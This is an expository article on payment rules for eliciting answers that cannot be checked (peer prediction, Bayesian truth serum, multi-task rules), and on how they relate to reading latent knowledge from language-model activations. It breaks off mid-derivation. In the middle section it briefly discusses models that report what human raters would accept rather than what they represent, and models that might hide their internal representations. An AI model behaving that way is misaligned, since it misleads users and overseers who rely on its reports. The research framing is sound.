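# What mechanisms for eliciting unverifiable answers teach about reading knowledge inside AI models

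## Two ways to get answers that nobody can check

Information elicitation is the study of how to get people to reveal what they know. It is easiest when the truth comes out later. If a forecaster gives the chance of rain tomorrow, her employer can wait a day and pay her according to how good the forecast was. For many questions, the truth never comes out. Since the early 2000s, economists and computer scientists have designed payment rules for such questions that work by comparing different people's answers. AI researchers have since run into a similar problem with language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. A model may have information that its users lack, and on hard questions there may be no known correct answers to check it against. Some researchers have therefore tried to read the information directly from the model's internal computations, also without relying on known correct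 answers.

Answers that nobody can check are common. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 payment rules and gives everyday examples of where they apply. A drug trial relies on patients to report their own side effects. A policymaker who follows expert advice never sees the consequences of the policy she rejected. If a firm at risk of bankruptcy will pay its adviser only if it survives, she has an incentive to report that the risk is zero. When the truth does become available, Lehmann recommends scoring each answer against it, because honesty then pays regardless of what anyone else says.

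Comparing answers can help only if the answers are related. Two diners at the same restaurant tend to agree because they ate the same food. Two answers from one language model may instead be logically related, because if "yes" is the right answer to a question, "no" is wrong.

### Signals, reports and two graders

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004). They had in mind ratings on sites such as eBay and Amazon, where they saw two obstacles. Forming an opinion takes effort that mostly benefits other people, and a rater may hold back a bad verdict out of kindness or fear of retaliation. In their model, each rater privately observes a *signal*, an imperfect impression of the product's quality. She then sends a *report*, which may not match her signal. The *mechanism* is the rule that turns everybody's reports into payments.

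The raters also share a *common prior*. Before they see anything, they all assign the same probabilities to the possible qualities of the product, and they agree on how likely each quality is to produce each signal. Given the true quality, their signals are independent, so one rater's mistake does not make another's more likely.

A small example makes this concrete. Two graders, A and B, look at the same student's proof and must say whether it is correct. Beforehand, yes and no are equally likely. Each grader gets the right answer with probability 0.8, independently given the truth. If the truth is yes, both graders see "yes" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both see "no" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Each of the two ways to disagree has probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the truth is no, the 0.64 and the 0.04 change places. The average over the two equally likely truths is the joint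 table of the graders' signals:

| | B sees "yes" | B sees "no" |
|---|---|---|
| **A sees "yes"** | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| **A sees "no"** | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The graders agree with probability 0.34 + 0.34 = 0.68, compared with 0.5 for two people tossing coins. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) gives 2ε(1 − ε) as the general formula for the probability that two independent readings of a fair coin disagree when each is wrong with probability ε. For ε = 0.2, that probability is 0.32.

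A grader who sees "yes" should be 80% confident that the proof is correct, but only 68% confident that her colleague also saw "yes", since the colleague can be wrong too. Whoever collects the reports can judge the proof better than either grader can alone, if both report honestly. When both report "yes", the proof is correct with probability 0.32/0.34, or about 94%. When they disagree, the odds are even again.

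The table doesn't show which answer is true. Two graders who were each wrong 80% of the time would produce the same four numbers. So would two good graders who both swapped "yes" and "no". We call this swap *relabelling*, though its name in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) is "permutation strategy". To tell these cases apart, the person reading the reports needs something from outside them, such as a belief that graders are right more often than not.

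### Making honesty pay

A grader whose payment depends on her colleague's report has to think about what the colleague will do. A set of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium* when nobody can gain by changing her own strategy alone. Designers want a *truthful equilibrium*, in which everyone reports her signal, but the same rule may have other equilibria. Suppose the two graders each earn a dollar whenever their reports match. Honest graders earn it on 68% of questions, while a pair that always answers "yes" earns it on all of them. Wang (2024) points out in the lecture slides *Information Elicitation* that these constant answers are also equilibria and pay more than honesty. They are *uninformative equilibria*, in which the reports carry no information about the signals.

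To do better, designers borrowed a tool from forecasting, where outcomes can be checked. A *proper scoring rule* is a formula for paying a forecaster after the outcome is known, under which she expects to earn most by reporting her real probability. The obvious formula, which Wang gives as an example, lacks this property. It pays the forecaster q if it rains and 1 − q if it does not, where q is the chance of rain she reported. If she believes the chance is 0.6, she expects to earn 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which rises with q, so she will report that rain is certain.

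If a forecaster reports a probability q of rain, the logarithmic rule pays her ln q if it rains and ln(1 − q) if it does not. If she believes the probability is p, her expected payment is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The slope in q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p, where the expected payment is highest. For p = 0.6, an honest forecast earns about −0.67 on average and an exaggerated forecast of 0.9 earns about −0.98. The negative sign is harmless because the employer can add a constant. One drawback is that a forecaster who reports certainty and is wrong owes an infinite amount. Miller and colleagues applied such rules to uncheckable questions by using another rater's report, instead of the weather, as the outcome to be forecast.

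The other tool is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Shannon's version compares each cell of the joint table, p(a, b), with the value it would have if the two graders were unrelated, p(a)p(b), then sums p(a, b) × ln[p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))] over all the cells. In the example, the unrelated value is 0.25 in every cell and the sum is about 0.066. Two graders who always saw the same thing would reach ln 2, about 0.693. Each grader's mutual information with the truth is about 0.193, nearly three times her mutual information with the other grader. Robertson uses this kind of gap to argue that the information two noisy readers share understates what either one has learned about the task.

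*Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) uses "mutual information" more broadly, for any measure that is zero when reports are independent and that never rises when someone garbles her report. If grader A stops reading half of the proofs and tosses a coin for them, agreement falls from 0.68 to 0.59, and Shannon's measure falls from 0.066 to about 0.016. If both graders always answer "yes", agreement rises to 1 but mutual information drops to zero. Kong and Schoenebeck proposed paying people by the mutual information between their reports because garbling can never increase it, a property called *information monotonicity*.

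The mathematics behind these incentives is much more settled than whether they work on real people. Lehmann found limited and generally weak evidence that they increase truth-telling, and attributed much of this to their complexity. A respondent who cannot see how her report affects her payment has little reason to change it.

### Why read a model from the inside

Developers train a language model by adjusting its internal weights so that text with a better score becomes more likely, but text that scores well can be false. According to *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), a model trained to imitate human writing may learn common misconceptions, and a model trained to produce text that people rate highly may make errors that the raters cannot detect. Burns and colleagues doubted that larger models alone would solve this, because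 the problem lies in the training objective. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, consider good human supervision difficult or impossible to get for models with superhuman abilities.

The research problem is called *eliciting latent knowledge*. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines "latent" relative to an observer. A fact is latent for anyone who cannot observe it directly, and the relevant observer here is the person asking the question. In one of the paper's examples, a drone streams camera and laser-ranging data to its operator, who receives the same raw points as the AI but cannot interpret them. The shapes of the objects ahead are latent for both, but the AI may have much better guesses about them, which an honest system would report.

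Christiano and colleagues, who posed the problem in 2021, worried about a system that reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates their distinction between this "human simulator" and a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents. Wherever the judges get the answer right, an accurate translator and the simulator respond identically, so rewarding correct answers cannot separate them. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Their theorem doesn't show how often training goes wrong in practice, but it is still a good reason to look at something besides behaviour.

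The obvious candidate is the model's *activations*, the numbers that each layer of the network computes while it processes a text. Researchers can record all of them. A *linear probe* is a small classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. Researchers usually fit the weights on examples with known labels. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Bürger and colleagues ran true and false statements through Llama-3-8B, a small open model. Their classifier used the activations at layer 12, after some preprocessing, and told true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy on a test set.

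That probe needed labels, which hard questions lack. Researchers could train a probe on easy questions and hope that it transfers to hard ones, but transfer has failed in simple cases. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which truth probes failed on negated statements. Such probes may have picked up features that only correlated with truth in the training data.

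Burns and colleagues looked for a method that needs no labels. They take a question such as "Are cats mammals?", complete it once with "Yes" and once with "No" to form a *contrast pair*, and record the activations for both versions. Exactly one version is true, so their probabilities of being true should add up to one, even if nobody knows which version is true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a probe that meets this requirement. *Latent knowledge* here means whatever the activations hold about the right answer, whether or not it shows in the model's output.

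In a companion post, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge ..." Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns gives a further reason to avoid labels. Questions beyond human ability are a new situation for a method that depends on human judgement, but not necessarily for one that never used it. The second method's success on questions people can check is therefore some evidence about how it will do on questions they cannot. The argument is reasonable but far from conclusive. Burns guesses that the models of the time represented only something like "what a human would say is true". More recently, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built tests that more closely resemble hard real tasks, and no method they tried was reliable on them.

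*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct measurement of whether a model knows things that its answers leave out. It pairs correct answers to a question with incorrect ones, and defines knowledge as the share of pairs in which a given score ranks the correct answer higher. An external score uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to words, while an internal score can use the model's activations, through a probe. On about 1,700 factual questions and three open models, measured knowledge was higher with the internal score than with any external one, with an average relative gap of 40%. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

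The gap differed between models, at 57% for one and 14% for another. The probe had also learned from labelled answers, so the study shows that the information is there but not that anyone could find it without such labels. Activations may also reflect something other than truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, conclude that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge. Some false outputs have activations much like those of factual ones, and standard detection methods miss them.

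### A grader responds to payment, a fixed network does not

A mechanism changes what a strategic person wants to say. If the designer stops paying the two graders for matching and starts paying them for mutual information, their reports may change immediately, even though their signals have not. A probe, by contrast, reads a fixed system. Burns and colleagues leave the model's weights alone, so computing a score on its activations does not change how it answers. If a developer trains the model on that score, however, the model changes in response and starts to resemble the paid grader. In his post, Burns also assumes that the model is not actively trying to obscure its representations.

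It is also less clear what a model's signal would be. A grader has an impression of the proof and could state it, but Burns says his paper does not show that existing models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense.

On the AI side, the probe is the part that adapts. The search tries different weightings of the activations and keeps the one with the best score, whether or not it is useful. A probe that gives 0.5 to both halves of every contrast pair perfectly meets the requirement that the two values add up to 1, just as two graders who always answer "yes" match perfectly. The graders do this because it pays, but the search can produce such a probe without any motive, because the requirement allows it.

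## Paying for answers to a single question

The simplest way to pay for answers that nobody can check is to reward people whose answers match. This rule, called *output agreement*, was widely used before anyone had analysed it properly. In the ESP Game, which von Ahn and Dabbish introduced in 2004, two players see the same image, type words that describe it, and score when both type the same word. In *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, Waggoner and Chen (2013) report that players had labelled more than 100 million images this way, and try to explain why such a crude rule works.

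### Paying for matching answers

When the two graders earn a dollar for each match, honesty is an equilibrium. If the other grader is honest, a grader who sees "yes" expects to earn $0.68 by reporting it and only $0.32 by lying. But honesty still pays less than always saying "yes", which earns the pair the full dollar every time.

The honest equilibrium is also fragile. It exists here because correct and incorrect proofs are equally common. If 90% of the proofs were correct, a grader who saw "no" should still think the proof was probably correct, and would expect her colleague to say "yes" with probability 0.62. She would then earn more by saying "yes", even if her colleague were honest. Miller and colleagues describe the same problem on eBay. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so a payment for agreement gives her a reason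 to hide an experience that other buyers need to know about.

Waggoner and Chen show that output agreement can reliably elicit *common knowledge*, meaning things that everybody knows, everybody knows that everybody knows, and so on. They prove that for any question with one best answer given a set of beliefs, some output-agreement rule has an equilibrium in which people give the answer their common knowledge supports, and anyone who answers differently does strictly worse. Two players of the ESP Game who see a dog can each count on the other to see it, but a player who recognises a rare breed has little reason to type its name. The graders share even less, because neither knows what the other saw in a particular proof. The theorem then guarantees only an answer based on the prior, and that answer is the same for every proof.

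People who reason carefully about each other can reach a worse outcome. In an example from Waggoner and Chen, adapted here to graders, 40% of proofs are wrong, 35% are correct but too hard for grader B to follow, and 25% are correct and easy for B. Grader A always knows whether a proof is correct, but not whether B can follow it. B recognises the easy proofs but cannot tell the other two kinds apart.

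If B is honest, he says "yes" to the easy proofs and "no" to the rest, since 40 of the remaining 75 are wrong. When A sees a correct proof, she calculates that B will say "no" with probability 35/60, or 58%, so she says "no" as well. She therefore says "no" to every proof, and B's best response is to do the same. For a quarter of the proofs, both graders know the proof is correct but say it is wrong. Waggoner and Chen don't claim that real people reason this way. They also show that the problem disappears for questions that ask for an average, such as an estimate of the number of cells in an image, if the payment falls with the square of the distance between the two answers.

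Waggoner and Chen prove that no rule that bases payments only on people's reports can make honesty strictly the best choice for every possible group. In their proof, one expert is in a group of people who otherwise know nothing about the question. The other people's reports are the same whatever the truth is, so the expert can always give the same report without being paid less. A designer could pay everyone a flat fee, but that would give the expert no reason either to lie or to be honest. To do better, the designer must know something about what the respondents know, or rule out some kinds of information that they might have.

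Waggoner and Chen also prove that at least one uninformative equilibrium exists whenever people choose from a finite list of answers. If everyone else ignores their signals, a grader can't use her own signal to predict what they will say, so she can ignore it too. The graders are then playing an ordinary game with finitely many moves, and Nash proved that every such game has an equilibrium. Graders may not earn much in this equilibrium, and much of the later work on these rules tries to make them earn less in it than they would by answering honestly.

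### Turning a report into a forecast

Miller and colleagues proposed *peer prediction* to fix the problem with unpopular answers. The grader still says only "yes" or "no". The designer works out what a grader who honestly gives that answer should expect her colleague to say, and scores this forecast against the colleague's actual answer with the logarithmic rule.

In the running example, a report of "yes" becomes a forecast that the colleague will say "yes" with probability 0.68. The grader receives ln 0.68, or about −0.386, if he does, and ln 0.32, or about −1.139, if he does not. If he is honest, her expected scores after seeing "yes" are:

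- honest report: 0.68 × (−0.386) + 0.32 × (−1.139) ≈ −0.627
- false report: 0.32 × (−0.386) + 0.68 × (−1.139) ≈ −0.898

Honesty does better because the logarithmic rule is proper. Miller et al. prove that the same holds for any proper scoring rule, as long as different signals lead to different forecasts of the colleague's report. They call this condition *stochastic relevance*.

When both answers are equally common, peer prediction is output agreement with different payments, since every match pays −0.386 and every mismatch −1.139. The two rules create different incentives when one answer is more common. If 90% of proofs are correct, a "yes" report is scored as a forecast that the colleague has a 78% chance of saying "yes", and a "no" report as a forecast of 62%. A grader who sees "no" expects −0.666 if she is honest and −0.739 if she lies. Honesty pays more even though she expects her colleague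 to disagree, because the forecast for a "no" report already includes that expectation.

This only works if the designer has the right numbers. If he wrongly believed that half of the proofs were correct, he would pay the same amounts as in the balanced case, and a grader who saw "no" would again do better by saying "yes". Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the numbers from past ratings. They also suggest that, if raters have private beliefs about how common good products are, the designer ask for those beliefs before the raters see the product.

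The rule also assumes that a rater's signal contains everything she knows about what her peer will say. Miller and colleagues give the example of an economist on a review panel who has some idea of how computer scientists will judge a proposal and may shift her report towards their view. They recommend asking for a separate report on each relevant aspect of the proposal, although this cannot remove every cue that reviewers share.

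The designer can also pay graders for the effort of reading a proof. A grader who has not read the proof expects a payment of −0.763 whatever she reports, so reading it is worth about 0.136 to her. Honesty remains the best choice if the designer multiplies every payment by the same positive number. If the effort of reading is equivalent to losing $2 for her, a multiplier of 15 is enough, provided that her colleague also reads and reports honestly.

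If her colleague always says "yes", she earns −0.386 by doing the same and −1.139 by saying "no". "Always yes" is therefore an equilibrium, and it pays more than the −0.627 that honest graders expect. Two graders who both swap "yes" and "no" also expect −0.627, so the payments do not discourage relabelling either.

To guard against collusion, Miller and colleagues suggested choosing each rater's peer at random after the reports are in, and looking for suspicious patterns in the ratings. They also showed that, with three or more raters, the designer can charge each rater for someone else's score, so that the payments add up to zero and collusion can't make everyone richer. But raters who all say "yes" would each earn zero, the same as equally skilled honest raters earn on average, without doing the reading. Later designers used answers to many questions to make always giving the same answer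 less profitable.

### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed the *Bayesian truth serum*, which does not require the designer to know the prior. Each person gives her own answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, give the score of a person who chooses answer k as:

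ln(xₖ / yₖ) + α × Σⱼ xⱼ ln(pⱼ / xⱼ)

Here xₖ is the share of people who choose k, and yₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for k. The person's own prediction for answer j is pⱼ, and α is a positive weight that the designer chooses. The first term, the *information score*, is positive when an answer is more common than people predicted. The second term penalises inaccurate predictions. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

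The rule relies on people treating their own experience as evidence about others. In a very large group of graders like A and B, those who see "yes" predict that 68% will say "yes", and those who see "no" predict 32%. A grader who sees "yes" therefore thinks the others, on average, underestimate how common "yes" is. She expects it to be surprisingly common, so she expects to gain by choosing it.

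Suppose everyone is honest and the proof is correct. Then 80% of the graders say "yes". The geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" is 0.68^0.8 × 0.32^0.2, or about 0.585, so "yes" scores ln(0.8/0.585) ≈ 0.313. For "no", the actual share is 20% and the mean prediction is about 0.372, so "no" scores about −0.621. If the proof is wrong, the two scores swap. A grader who sees "yes" is 80% confident that the proof is correct, so she expects an information score of 0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 0.621 ≈ 0.126 if she says "yes" and about −0.434 if she says "no".

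Graders have less reason to give uninformative answers here than under peer prediction. If everyone says "yes" and predicts that everyone will, the information score is ln(1/1) = 0. It is also zero if everyone tosses a coin and predicts an even split. Coin-tossing is an equilibrium in a very large group, because both answers score zero and nobody can improve on a perfect prediction. Honest graders' predictions lower their scores by α × 0.126 on average, so they outscore coin-tossers if α is below 1. At α = 1, the value that Frank and colleagues used, all the scores add up to zero, so a group's average score is the same whether it is honest or not.

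The predictions also help combine answers. In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed selecting the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one whose actual share most exceeds its predicted share. MIT's page about this research, *Bayesian truth serum*, describes the predictions as revealing "meta-knowledge", or what people know about other people's knowledge.

Suppose 65% of graders miss a subtle gap in a proof. They call the proof correct and expect 90% of graders to agree. The other 35% spot the gap but realise it is easy to miss, so they expect 70% to call the proof correct. On average, graders predict that 17% will say "incorrect", but 35% do, so the rule selects the right answer against the majority. *Mechanisms for Making Accurate Decisions in Biased Crowds* (Riley, 2015) studies rules of this kind. Riley argues that the predictions can reveal the correct answer when the majority is wrong,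 but also proves that under some conditions such rules cannot beat the majority. The rules also don't protect against relabelling: if every grader swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in both their answers and their predictions, the surprisingly popular answer would be wrong.

Waggoner and Chen compare what the three rules assume. The table combines their comparison with the payments from the running example. The truth serum payments include only the information score.

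| | Output agreement | Peer prediction | Bayesian truth serum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each person reports** | an answer | her signal | her signal and a prediction of others' answers |
| **The designer must know** | nothing about people's information | the common prior and how signals arise | nothing about people's information |
| **Common prior** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Other assumptions** | none | different signals lead to different forecasts | signals are independent given the truth and equally reliable for everyone; different signals lead to different beliefs |
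| **People needed** | two | two | a very large group |
| **Honest graders expect** | 0.68 | −0.627 | 0.126 |
| **Graders who always say "yes" earn** | 1 | −0.386 | 0 |

Designers have relaxed some of these assumptions, but their mechanisms have other limits. Witkowski and Parkes developed a version of the truth serum that works with three people, but only for questions with two possible signals. They also designed a form of peer prediction that needs no common prior. Each person must make one prediction before she receives her signal and another afterwards, which is impractical if she has already eaten at the restaurant.

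### Experiments with small groups and large surveys

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) reported the best-known negative result in *Trick or Treat*. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and told them a story about Halloween. In the story, a group of children visits a house that is equally likely to be type A or type B. M&M's make up 20% of the sweets at an A house and 70% at a B house, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown pays each child based on what all of them say.

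Nearly 2,000 people played 861 games. In the peer-prediction games, fixed groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds. They could not talk to each other, but they saw a summary of what the others had claimed in earlier rounds. The researchers showed them the payment table and tested their understanding with a quiz. Each player received $1 plus a bonus equal to her average payment per round.

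In one version, two matching claims of "M&M's" paid $1.50 and two matching claims of "gummy bears" paid $1.20, while honest players could expect $0.91. The share of games in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8% at the start to about 46% at the end. Players settled on honesty in only about 5% of games. A second version used plain output agreement, paying $1.50 for any match and $0.10 for any mismatch. By the end, players had settled on gummy bears, the slightly more common sweet, in 36% of games and on honesty in fewer than 4%.

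Gao and colleagues then tried two payment tables meant to discourage collusion. In one, four identical claims were no longer an equilibrium, and in the other, identical claims paid only $0.15 each while honesty paid about $0.50. Few groups colluded under either table, but no group settled on honesty. Many players seemed to choose more or less at random, perhaps because the tables were hard to understand. But when people played alone for a flat $0.90 per round, two thirds were honest throughout. Gao and colleagues suggest that honesty was the easiest option under flat pay, and that the payment rules prompted people to look for alternatives.

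Frank and colleagues got a more encouraging result with the truth serum. They asked people to flip a coin five times in private and report the results, and paid a cent for every head. They told the truth-serum group, 1,822 people, that an algorithm would assess their honesty and that the top-scoring third would get an extra $0.50. Honest reports would contain about 50% tails. The control group of 2,032 people reported 43% and the truth-serum group 47%, so the treatment removed more than half of the apparent lying.

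In a second experiment, about 3,000 people rolled dice and earned more for reporting higher numbers. The truth-serum groups' reports were again closer to what fair dice would produce. One of these groups saw a live score beside each option and the other did not, but their reports of individual rolls did not differ significantly. Frank and colleagues did not explain the formula to either group. They also ran control groups with higher pay and found no increase in honesty from the money alone.

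The truth serum itself probably did not cause the improvement. People learn nothing about other people's tosses from the result of their own fair coin toss, so they should make the same predictions whether they got heads or tails, and the theory gives no reason to expect honest reports. Frank and colleagues did find that people who reported more heads predicted more heads from others, but cheats who assume that others cheat would produce the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge that the threat of an honesty-measuring algorithm may explain the improvement in the group that saw no scores.

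The same doubt applies to a 2012 survey by John, Loewenstein and Prelec, which Gao and colleagues describe. Psychologists in that survey admitted to more questionable research practices when the truth serum determined their rewards. They too knew only that the scoring method rewarded honesty and came from an article in *Science*. In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) report that peer prediction performed about as well on their online polling platform as prediction markets, in which people trade bets on future events. That is evidence about the quality of the forecasts, but not about whether individuals were honest.

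### A bet simple enough to explain

Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, argue that researchers have rarely used peer prediction in surveys because it is too hard to explain. They propose a bet on a yes-or-no question instead. Everyone first learns what share of "yes" answers to expect. People who say "yes" then earn the actual share minus the expected share, and people who say "no" earn the reverse.

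In a large group of graders, the prior expected share of "yes" answers is 50%. A grader who sees "yes" expects 68% of honest graders to say "yes", so she expects to gain 18% of the stake by saying "yes" and to lose 18% by saying "no". The graders need to agree only on the expected share, not on the whole prior. Reading the proof is worthwhile for her if she values the effort at less than 18% of the stake.

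Uninformative equilibria remain, but they pay nothing, because the designer cancels the bets if everybody gives the same answer. This is a fairly weak defence against an organised group. If 99 people out of 100 said "yes", each of them would earn 0.49 of the stake. The one who answered differently would lose the same amount, and the others would have to compensate that person.

Baillon and colleagues first tested whether the bet makes people put more effort into their answers. They showed 210 American students pairs of virtual boxes containing yellow and blue balls, and asked which box in each pair was the real one. Before answering, students could draw a ball from the real box if they first counted the zeros in a grid of digits. Compared with a flat fee, peer betting raised the share of counting tasks that students completed by 14 to 16 percentage points. Paying for correct answers, which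 was possible because the researchers knew which box was real, raised it by 23 points. Students who drew a ball usually answered in line with its colour under all three payment schemes, so the bet increased effort rather than honesty.

The second study used questions whose answers the researchers could not check. In the autumn of 2020, 642 students in the UK said whether they had recently been in situations that broke Covid-19 guidance, such as standing too close to someone in a queue. One group received a flat fee, and a second received the same fee and saw the previous week's answers. A third bet on whether that week's share of admissions would be higher or lower than the previous week's.

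When the questions asked about things that had happened at least once, people who bet were 8 to 11 percentage points more likely to admit them than people paid the flat fee. People who bet showed no comparable increase when the questions asked about things that had happened at least twice. Seeing the previous week's answers without betting made no significant difference.

An increase in admissions does not necessarily mean that people answered more honestly. The starting figures came from a flat-fee survey in which people may have hidden some of their behaviour. Anyone who expected the new payments to increase admissions could profit by saying "true", whatever she had done. This explanation is less likely because the effect persisted the following week, when the comparison figures came from people who had themselves been betting. It is still possible, though, because the pandemic was also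 getting worse and people may have expected answers to change.

### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how much people had to gain by lying. In the Halloween game, honesty took no effort and carried no stigma. Most people were honest for a flat fee, so a payment rule could reduce honesty much more than it could increase it. By contrast, Frank and colleagues paid people to lie, and Baillon and colleagues studied answers that took effort or were mildly embarrassing. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may be suitable when honesty is much harder than strategic behaviour.

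The studies also differed in how easily people could collude. The Halloween players met the same few partners repeatedly and could see what those partners had claimed. Most of the collusion on M&M's developed over the 20 rounds, so the same rule would have looked much better in a single round. Respondents in the large surveys could not learn from each other this way. Hiding the formula may also have helped Frank and colleagues, since people cannot easily exploit a rule they do not know. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Baillon and colleagues explained their bet and still found positive effects.

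None of these experiments separately varied the temptation to lie, the chance to learn and the clarity of the rule. A more demanding test of peer betting would have small, fixed groups play many rounds with their past answers visible. If people still made an effort and reported honestly, the case for using peer betting outside one-off surveys would be much stronger.

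## Using many questions to remove empty agreement

If graders A and B always say "yes", their reports match on every proof, but A's report on one proof also matches B's report on a different proof. Honest graders agree more often about the same proof than about two unrelated ones. With answers to several similar questions, a designer can measure this difference and reward only the agreement that comes from the proofs themselves.

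### Subtracting the agreement that would occur anyway

Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed the first such rule in 2013, for questions with two possible answers. The designer picks a bonus question that both graders, A and B, answered, and a different penalty question for each. Both graders earn 1 if their reports on the bonus question match, and lose 1 if A's report on her penalty question matches B's report on his. The graders do not know in advance which role each question will play.

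*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) gives an example, adapted here to proofs. Grader A reads proofs 1 and 2, and grader B reads proofs 2, 3 and 4. Both say "yes" to proof 2, the bonus question. A says "no" to proof 1, while B says "no" to proof 3 and "yes" to proof 4. If the designer picks B's penalty question at random, the two penalty reports match half the time, so each grader expects 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both had said "yes" to everything, each would have earned 1 − 1 = 0.

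In the running example, honest graders agree on 68% of the proofs they share, and their reports on different proofs match 50% of the time, so they earn 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18 per bonus question. Graders who always say "yes" earn 1 − 1 = 0, and graders who toss coins earn 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The expected payment is also zero if one grader ignores the proofs and the other grades them carefully.

The subtraction also protects unpopular answers. If 90% of proofs are correct, a grader who sees "no" expects her colleague to say "yes" with probability 0.62, so she has an incentive to lie under output agreement. But her colleague says "yes" to 74% of proofs overall. Her answer is as likely to count towards the penalty as towards the bonus, so saying "yes" is worth 0.62 − 0.74 = −0.12 to her, and saying "no" is worth 0.38 − 0.26 = 0.12. Unlike in peer prediction, the designer does not need to know how common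 correct proofs are.

Shnayder and colleagues explain why the rule works by subtracting from each cell of the joint table the value it would have if the reports were unrelated. In the running example that value is 0.25, which leaves:

| | B sees "yes" | B sees "no" |
|---|---|---|
| **A sees "yes"** | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| **A sees "no"** | −0.09 | +0.09 |

Honest graders earn the sum of the two positive cells, which is 0.18. If A always says "yes", her reports match B's whenever B says "yes", so she earns the sum of the first column. Every row and column adds up to zero, so she earns nothing on average.

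### Questions with more than two answers

Graders can sometimes beat this rule when they have more answers to choose from. Suppose two graders must call each proof "wrong", "incomplete" or "correct", and the first two are hard to tell apart. Each grader sees "wrong" for 25% of proofs, "incomplete" for 25% and "correct" for 50%. The two graders both see "wrong" for 12% of proofs, "incomplete" for 12% and "correct" for 40%. For another 16%, one sees "wrong" and the other "incomplete".

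Honest graders agree on 64% of proofs and would agree on 37.5% by chance, so they earn the difference, 0.265. If both instead report "wrong" for every proof they judge "wrong" or "incomplete", they agree on 80% and would agree on 50% by chance, so they earn 0.30. The rule therefore rewards them for not distinguishing wrong proofs from incomplete ones.

This problem is common in real grading. Shnayder and colleagues analysed 325,523 peer assessments from a large online course platform, covering 104 questions. On a five-point scale, when one student gave a 2, another was more likely than usual to give a 3. Only about a third of the questions with three possible grades were free of such correlations between different grades, and none of those with four or five were.

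Under their solution, *correlated agreement*, the designer counts two answers as a match if pairs of graders see them on the same question more often than chance would predict, even if the answers differ. He still subtracts matches between answers to different questions. In the example, "wrong" and "incomplete" count as a match, so honest graders earn 0.30 and gain nothing by merging the two. More generally, honest graders collect every positive cell of the table and none of the negative ones, so no other strategy can earn more. Graders who ignore their signals still earn zero. For yes-or-no questions on which graders tend to agree, this is the same as the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule.

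Merging "wrong" and "incomplete" no longer raises the expected reward, but it doesn't lower it either. Shnayder and colleagues prove that for tables like this one, no rule of this type can make honesty strictly better than every alternative, even if the designer knows the whole table. In their data, about half of the questions had no such interchangeable answers.

The designer needs to know only which pairs of answers occur together more often than chance, and can estimate this from the reports by using half of the questions to set the scores for the other half. Graders would have little reason to distort the estimate, because the correct one already allows the highest possible payment. Estimating the pairs makes the guarantee only approximate, and the number of questions needed for a given precision grows roughly with the cube of the number of possible answers.

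### The determinant rule

Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, honesty is best only if the other grader is honest too. If B swaps "yes" and "no", an honest A earns 0.32 − 0.5 = −0.18, and she would do better to swap as well. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) presents a rule under which she can't do better than honesty whatever B does, provided he treats every question the same way.

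The rule uses the *determinant* of the joint table. For a two-by-two table, the determinant is the product of the top-left and bottom-right cells minus the product of the other two. Honest graders have a determinant of 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09. If both graders always say "yes", one cell contains 1 and the others contain 0, so the determinant is zero. It is zero whenever the graders' reports are unrelated, because the rows of the table are then proportional.

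To see why garbling cannot help, suppose that A says "yes" with probability a after seeing "yes", and with probability b after seeing "no". These numbers form a small matrix that describes her strategy:

| | After seeing "yes" | After seeing "no" |
|---|---|---|
| **Says "yes"** | a | b |
| **Says "no"** | 1 − a | 1 − b |

Its determinant is a(1 − b) − b(1 − a) = a − b. Multiplying this matrix by the table of signals gives the table of reports, and the determinant of a product is the product of the determinants. So:

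determinant of reports = (a − b) × determinant of signals

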